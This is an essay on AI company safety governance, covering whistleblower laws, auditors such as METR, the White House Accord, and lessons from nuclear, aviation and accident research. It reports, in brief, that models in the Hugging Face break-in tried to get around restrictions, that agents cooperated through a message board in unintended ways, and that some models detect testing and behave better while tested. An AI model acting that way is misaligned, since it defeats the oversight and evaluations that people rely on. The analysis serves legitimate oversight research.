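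The plant had many other problems, and its owner had shut down all three reactors by early 1996. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, recounts that the owner, an independent contractor and NRC inspectors each investigated and found that safety problems had accumulated because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. The NRC had fined the company for individual acts of retaliation it could substantiate, and a federal law had protected nuclear whistleblowers since 1978, but the fines and the law were not enough to make workers feel safe.

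On 24 October 1996 the NRC went further and ordered the company to write a comprehensive plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan. In its own review, the NRC had blamed the continuing trouble on the work environment and management failures (NRC, 1996). The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, whose appointment needed the NRC's approval. An order in August had already required an independent check of the plant's design.

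None of the reactors could restart until the company had submitted the plan. Before deciding on Unit 3, the commissioners also asked for evidence on three matters listed in an NRC paper: whether staff could raise concerns safely and had an effective programme for doing so, whether the company's oversight and quality checks had improved, and how the NRC would follow up on work left until after the restart. Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998 and Unit 2 the following year, but Unit 1 never reopened.

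In early 1999 the NRC's staff recommended to the commissioners that the third-party oversight end (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*). Commissioner Merrifield agreed, citing objective evidence of improvement since Unit 3 restarted and the company's plans for further independent audits (NRC, 1999).

It is hard to say how much the outside monitor contributed, because the company also had new managers and was losing so much money that the Union of Concerned Scientists says it nearly went bankrupt. The NRC's $2.1 million fine, a record at the time, was small compared with those losses. But the order gave managers a new reason to listen to employees. Safety concerns could still disrupt the schedule, but now employees' fear of raising them could too, because the NRC would ask about that fear before it let a reactor restart.

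People who take a warning to a regulator can meet the same delay and disbelief they met inside their company. The NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) announced that a judge would re-examine the company's 1996 dismissal of employees. The agency's inspector general had questioned how the NRC handled complaints that the company dismissed some of them for raising concerns.

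### What the nuclear and aviation laws protect

American whistleblower law is a set of separate statutes for particular industries. The two most relevant here are section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which covers nuclear workers, and AIR21, which Congress passed in 2000 for aviation.

| | Nuclear | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees of plant operators and their contractors, and staff of the NRC and the Energy Department | Employees of airlines and their contractors and, explicitly since 2020, of aircraft manufacturers |
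| What they may report | Suspected violations of nuclear safety law, to the employer or the government | Suspected violations of aviation safety rules, to the employer or the government |
| Deadline to complain of retaliation | 180 days | 90 days |
| Remedies | Job back, lost pay, compensation, legal costs | The same |
| If the Labor Department takes too long | The employee can go to federal court after a year | No such right |

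Under both laws, an employee must have reasonably believed that something was wrong, but she doesn't have to be right. She must show that her report was a contributing factor in her punishment. The employer then loses unless it shows, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. In a 2024 case under a financial whistleblower law that uses the same test, the Supreme Court ruled that the employee doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate. Putting this burden on the employer makes sense because it holds most of the records of why it punished her.

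The remedies arrive late, however, because a case can take years and a launch may be weeks away. Neither statute requires anyone to postpone the launch, so the statutes do little to raise *p*, the chance that speaking works. They lower *c*, the cost of speaking, but don't eliminate it. If an engineer loses two years' pay, $600,000 in all, and has a 30% chance of winning her case, her expected back pay is $180,000, and it can't repair her reputation with other employers.

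Rewards for whistleblowers might do more. In a 2010 study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, and 14% in industries without such rewards. The industries differ in other ways, and a reward drawn from recovered money wouldn't work for a danger that hasn't caused any losses yet. The AI laws described below offer no such reward.

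### What AI employees can report in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a *covered employee*, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the company punishes her, she can ask a court for a quick order to stop it, and the burden of proof is similar to that in the nuclear and aviation laws.

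The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might be the first to notice a problem. The tester in the earlier examples would qualify, but a designer who sees the same behaviour probably would not, nor would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report a violation of law.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This could be the most useful part of the law for ordinary warnings, because it gets them past middle managers and ensures some kind of reply. But if a model is due out in three weeks, a quarterly update may not reach officers and directors before the release.

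In the European Union, the AI Act relies on an older directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law. It covers more people than California's law, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. If a whistleblower shows that she reported a breach and then suffered some harm at work, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. The directive has formally covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. People can report to the European AI Office through its encrypted channel. They may also go public in some cases, for instance if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

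No equivalent federal law exists in the United States. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay. With double pay, the engineer in the example above would break even with a 50% chance of winning. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that backed the bill. As of June 2026, the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

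### Incidents that companies must report

Both California and the EU also require companies to report some incidents themselves, whether or not an employee complains.

| | California | European code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that causes injury or death; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious security breaches; disruption of critical infrastructure |
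| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European AI Office |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would count under California's law only if the models' efforts to get around restrictions met the definition of deception. That definition excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, so lawyers could disagree about whether the break-in counts. It seems to fit the European list more easily, as a security breach.

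These reporting duties can't help with a warning that stops partway up the company, because somebody has to recognise an incident before the company can report it. Staff at OpenAI saw forbidden behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handle incidents didn't hear about it. The rules also mostly don't cover near misses. Under the aviation system, a pilot reports that she nearly descended into a mountain, but California generally requires an AI developer to report only after the equivalent of a crash.

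### Dangerous but legal

Suppose a tester finds that a model helps with cyberattacks when requests are rephrased, and the company plans to release it anyway. That may be legal. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat published in full, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

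They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Companies have reason to resist letting employees publicize their safety concerns when other channels have failed. An employee who is sincerely mistaken about a danger could publish details that help rivals or hackers, and she would decide whether the other channels had failed.

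SB 53 partly closes the gap by letting employees report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. But under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that seems likely to push a dozen vulnerable people toward suicide would fall well short of that threshold, and so would the flattering version of GPT-4o.

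The act also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promises to test every model for a certain danger and skips the test, it has broken the law, and a covered employee can report it. This makes the company's own policy enforceable from outside, but it also gives lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer. The federal bill is more direct. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, without setting a minimum number of victims.

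### OpenAI's exit agreements

A legal right to speak helps employees less if they think they have signed it away. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

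Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that had his signature and gave OpenAI similar powers, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

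OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. Anyone who signed and said nothing would have left no record, so nobody can count the warnings the agreements suppressed. Other confidentiality terms remained in place. In the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, staff complained that broad agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

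*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, relays Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of another dispute that year. Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had shared a memo about weak security with the company's directors, and he said the company gave him a formal warning for it. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. The company said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

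### The three dismissals of October 2026

A similar but larger argument broke out when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". All three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

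On 8 October, the fired OpenAI safety researchers published a letter to the company's safety bodies in which they denied misconduct. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the fullest account, summarising reports by TechCrunch and CNBC.

| | The researcher's account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. |
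| Balesni | He was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. |
| Wang | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, had not acted on her request to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. |

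They also denied leaking to The Information, a news site, about new models that would be harder to monitor. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but the company did not tell TechCrunch which policies the researchers had broken. An internal memo praised the researchers' work and said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including placing outside auditors within the company.

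No outsider has examined the evidence, so it would be unwise to pick a side. OpenAI needs rules about confidential research, and caring about safety doesn't exempt an employee from them. But the researchers say the company was still writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. The most informative evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material with outsiders but had not criticised the company. An independent lawyer could check that and publish the answer without revealing secrets.

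The dismissals may affect other employees whichever account is right. An outside audit relies on conversations with employees, and a researcher who reads that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR, but can't find out what he did wrong, will probably tell METR less. SB 53 offers her little reassurance because it protects reports to managers and government authorities, and METR is neither.

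### What the White House Accord requires

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It originally contained no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies accepted in December:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical safeguards |
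| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic in-house standards for those safeguards into force, and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

The commitments are voluntary, although President Trump called them "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audit, so a model could come out while the first one is still under way. The board committee could help because the auditor could take findings to it and not only to the executives who set the release date, but the companies promised only to aim for that meeting.

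### What METR could and could not establish

METR has more experience reviewing AI companies than most groups. It reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and several more in 2026, and Anthropic let it read nonpublic material. For a review published in March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. The outside review appears to have improved the report, but Anthropic had already released the model in early February.

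On 20 October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason gives less reassurance as models become more capable.

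METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is probably the best case for outside review so far, because an employee who published those examples might have lost her job, and people who read only the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

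The review also came late. Anthropic's report described its models as of 15 July, more than three months before METR published its review. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a newer model, Opus 5. A review on this schedule can't delay the release it describes, though it can influence the next one.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss shows what an earlier review can do. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't take it back after release. METR and other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing whether someone could retrain gpt-oss for harmful purposes. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and explained why it had rejected the others. METR (2025) thought the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. OpenAI still chose which advice to take, but it had to give its reasons to an outside reviewer that could publish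 a reply.

### Can an auditor who needs the company's permission find what staff cannot say?

Unlike an employee, an auditor doesn't need a promotion from the head of the product, and she can compare several companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their operations. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can use such a statement to judge a redacted document.

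An outside auditor's main weakness is that she sees only what the company shows her. Suppose a problem affects one test run in ten. An auditor who picks 20 runs at random has an 88% chance of including at least one that shows it. If the company picks the runs, a clean result proves only that it had 20 clean runs. Similarly, OpenAI chose the dates for the Hugging Face study, which kept the earlier warnings out of METR and Redwood Research's report, however good their work was.

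The best evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Companies there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, that randomly assigned auditors to some plants. A central fund paid those auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above the limit. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited later polluted less.

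AI auditors have no measurement as simple as a probe in a chimney, and only a few groups have the skills, so random assignment would be harder. The finding that auditors' incentives matter a lot applies more readily to AI. METR has relied on donations rather than fees from AI companies, which removes one of the problems in Gujarat, but it still needs the companies to give it access. Its October review shows that such a group can be blunt anyway. We can't tell whether it would have been blunter if Anthropic had no say over the next review, or whether a company that expected a harsh verdict would have invited it at all.

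Even an auditor with full access to the files may miss what staff know. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that Dyck and his colleagues studied, and auditors exposed 10%, although finding errors in the accounts is an auditor's job. At Millstone, Little Harbor interviewed workers about whether they felt able to raise concerns, and the regulator used its findings when deciding whether the reactors could run. METR's reviews have concentrated on the models and the evidence about them. If the new auditors under the Accord could interview randomly chosen employees without their managers, they might hear about problems that aren't in any document. For that to work, the companies would first have to promise not to punish anyone for what they told the auditors.

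## How far does accident research apply to AI companies?

Most research on how warnings get lost covers organisations that fly spacecraft, build aircraft, run reactors or treat patients. AI companies can borrow remedies tested in those industries if they lose warnings in the same ways. Otherwise, they could spend years copying procedures that don't suit them and feel safer than they are.

### Four mechanisms

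In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues make the fullest argument for applying accident research to AI. They studied the loss of Challenger, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, then looked for the same four mechanisms in AI companies.

| Mechanism | In the earlier accidents | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping launch schedule, and Boeing's race with Airbus | Competition among a few developers, and between the United States and China |
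| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that returned safely with damaged O-rings | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators who could not tell what was happening inside | Safety researchers who left and said their employers put products first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees who did much of the FAA's checking | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

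Their main conclusion is that a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster. They think AI companies are especially at risk, because NASA and Boeing had decades of experience, while no leading AI company is much more than ten years old.

The evidence that accident research applies to AI companies is uneven. For production pressure, Barkett and colleagues rely largely on theoretical work about AI races. The reported emails in which OpenAI executives said that testing had to move quickly are more direct evidence, though they concern one company. "Erosion" also seems the wrong word for what has happened to AI oversight. The FAA had authority over Boeing and delegated much of it, but AI developers never had such a regulator, and they now face more outside scrutiny than they did in 2023. Barkett and colleagues argue more convincingly that people learn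 to evaluate the most capable models mainly by building them, so outsiders could fall further behind in expertise even as they gain legal powers.

Normalisation of deviance can also be hard to apply to AI companies because it requires a standard to deviate from. NASA's designers had intended the O-rings not to erode at all. Many AI practices never had such a standard, so whatever the leading companies do tends to become the standard. Published safety policies help because outsiders can at least compare one version with the next.

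### Are AI companies drifting or learning?

Barkett and colleagues concede that they can't prove AI companies are drifting. Investigators usually get the full record only after a disaster. Staff departures and looser policies would fit slipping standards, but they would also fit a company that has learned a rule was too strict. AI faults are also harder to see. Engineers could take a booster apart and measure the damage to a seal, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault. Barkett and colleagues think this uncertainty makes the danger greater. They may be right, but the uncertainty also makes their theory harder to refute.

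One proposed partial test is to put each revision of a company's safety policy on a timeline with safety discoveries and competitors' moves. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become stricter or better defined. If standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

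Some policies already had such clauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found them at OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Anthropic's clause, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer built a model with dangerous capabilities but without equivalent safeguards. This is defensible, because one company's caution prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But such a clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone.

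The closest thing to a test so far is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments in these policies through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. They were also more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

This last difference is hard to explain by structure alone. As Zhu points out, structural secrecy should leave gaps in a company's account, because the people who write it don't know about every change, but it doesn't explain why bad news would be missing more often than good. The difference fits better with an older idea in sociology, that organisations maintain a respectable public front that differs from what they do.

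The exact figures deserve some caution. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the scheme, individually reviewed about a third of its decisions. A commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counted as weakened.

Zhu measured the direction of the changes but not what prompted them, so the timeline test still has to be done. It will be difficult, because only seven developers have published more than one numbered version of their policy, with nineteen revisions between them. Competitors also launch models so often that almost any revision will follow a launch. If rivals released an important model every three weeks on average, at random times, about 74% of revisions would come within four weeks after a launch even if companies ignored one another. A rival's launch can also provide safety information, if the new model reveals an unexpected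 danger. OpenAI's current rewrite of its framework follows both a serious incident and months of competition, so researchers could count it as evidence for either explanation. They would learn more from minutes of the meetings where executives agreed to the changes than from the dates.

### Is AI an ordinary engineering problem?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety methods. Their title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, and AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. They list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned:

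- Organisations underestimate risk.
- Incentives favour growth and release.
- Permanent rush uses up safety margins.
- Staff hide bad news.
- A system can fail even when every part works.
- Companies push responsibility onto operators and users.

One example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff ran a test showing that the bank was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. They responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, losses from higher rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. The warning was lost inside the department responsible for giving it, before reaching any other layer of management.

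The best support for their view comes from the software industry. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, agree with management in advance on how much failure is tolerable. A service with a target of 99.9% availability, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up this allowance, called an "error budget", delaying new features becomes acceptable. Executives can often overrule the delay, but the process deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Software companies therefore already have a way for technical evidence to change a release date without an engineer having to win an argument.

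Outages are frequent, easy to measure and costly to the company that has them. But nobody can keep a similar count of catastrophes a model might cause, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside.

AI also has at least one problem that seems new. Unlike an O-ring, some models can detect when someone is testing them, and they may behave better as a result.

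### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something engineers can install, like an operating system. They draw on *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a sociologist's review of writing about safety culture. Silbey found that writers on the subject said almost nothing about power or conflicting interests and often made the lowest-ranking workers responsible for safety.

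Her clearest example is the 2005 accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had relied heavily on individual injury rates to judge its safety. Those rates were improving, so the company was mistakenly confident that it was also controlling the dangers in how it designed and ran its plants. BP later named worker fatigue as one of the root causes. An independent panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

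An AI company could make the same mistake by training all its testers to speak up but not giving them more time to test before a launch. If a tester then missed a fault, managers could blame her for not raising it.

### Practices that may not transfer

Some sceptics in online discussions of AI safety think that most lessons from aviation and medicine won't transfer. They argue that pilots and surgeons do well-understood work, so people can write checklists for it and reasonably expect them to help, whereas AI researchers often don't know what will happen next. The sceptics also argue that a borrowed practice can do harm. If staff think a step is pointless, they start to skip it, and when nothing bad happens, skipping steps becomes normal. One suggestion in the forum discussion *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* is that companies should separate the rules that matter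 from those that exist to protect someone from blame.

Some evidence suggests that borrowed practices can become symbolic. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the disagreement wasn't genuine. The surgical checklist was also symbolic in the hospitals that recorded perfect use of it but skipped most of the checks.

But the sceptics' argument applies better to research than to releases. A large developer releases models several times a year and follows similar steps each time. "Is monitoring switched on for this test?" is an ordinary checklist question, and a truthful answer would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

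David Manheim, a researcher who wants the AI field to develop a safety culture, gives several reasons why this will be hard. People in the field disagree about what the risks are. Most of the harm is rare, lies in the future or falls on others, so staff don't get constant reminders of it. Other industries keep safety in mind through routines such as drills and checklists, but few of AI's dangers suit them. AI companies also took their habits from universities, where few researchers think about the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed.

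Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Pilots risk their own lives along with their passengers', but the managers at Boeing and NASA did not fly on the vehicles they approved. An AI company resembles an aircraft manufacturer more than a flight crew, so evidence from Boeing probably applies better than evidence from flight crews. Manheim also contrasts AI with industries where everything stops for a safety problem, but the operators of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant kept it running despite one.

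His point about disagreement is harder to answer. Everyone on a flight deck agrees that running out of fuel is dangerous, but people at AI companies disagree about how fast to go. Better reporting would not settle that dispute, because executives already know what their researchers fear.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and confusing instrument readings led operators to act on a mistaken picture of the reactor. Part of the core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully foresee. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time to respond. He called these *normal accidents*. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that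 can interact.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied that some organisations seemed to avoid such accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations* and studied examples such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. These organisations paid close attention to small failures, resisted simple explanations and let people with relevant knowledge decide in a crisis. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing.

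Papers on AI have drawn on both views. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses Perrow's account but cautions that applying it to a particular AI system requires explaining how the relevant parts interact. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the high-reliability view, arguing that "extreme rigor and mindfulness can prevent disasters".

If Perrow's theory applies to AI, serious accidents will happen even at careful companies, and some will give no warning that anyone could have passed on. Adding agents and monitoring systems could create new ways to fail. The remedy would be to keep dangerous systems apart, or not to build some of them. If the high-reliability researchers are right, companies that investigate small oddities and let junior staff stop work should have noticeably fewer accidents than their competitors.

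The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for both sides. Agents used a message board to cooperate in ways their developers had not intended, much as Perrow would expect. But staff had noticed the board weeks earlier, and closer attention might well have prevented the break-in, so the high-reliability explanation seems stronger in this case.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both Perrow's normal accident theory and high-reliability research. Perrow expected accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems and classed aviation as one, yet airliners rarely crash. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations with stable technology that staff understood almost completely, and where safety was usually a main purpose of the work. AI companies differ from those organisations in all three respects.

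Leveson and colleagues argue that designers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. An AI developer could similarly cut off its test machines from the internet and leave time between a test and a release. Leveson and colleagues also explain why sailors on an aircraft carrier can safely be allowed to stop a landing. An aircraft that flies round again is usually safe, so the sailor doesn't need to know much about the rest of the operation. Pausing a test of a new model is similar, but shutting down a model that hospitals already rely on could itself cause harm, so that decision needs someone who can see the wider effects.

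### The projects that ended well

Nearly all accident research starts with cases that ended in an accident. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure".

Suppose 900 of 1,000 hazardous projects have all four mechanisms, and ten of the 1,000 end in disaster. If the mechanisms make no difference, we would expect about nine of the ten disasters to have them. If the mechanisms triple the risk, we would expect between nine and ten. A researcher who studied only the disasters could hardly tell these possibilities apart. Even finding the mechanisms in all ten would prove little, because that would happen about 35% of the time even if the mechanisms made no difference. Managers at NASA made a similar mistake when they looked only at the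 flights with damaged O-rings.

High-reliability researchers have the opposite problem, because they start with organisations with good records, and a good record can be partly luck. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but in 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. The political scientist Scott Sagan found this and other near misses in previously classified archives, and Silbey considers his work perhaps the most important test of high-reliability theory.

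Researchers can partly avoid both problems by watching organisations on ordinary days, before anyone knows the outcome. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, Bourrier credits the high-reliability researchers with encouraging this kind of fieldwork. AI companies would suit it well because they release models often. An observer could record every objection before each release, note what managers did about it, and check a year later which objections had been right. No AI company has yet published such a record.
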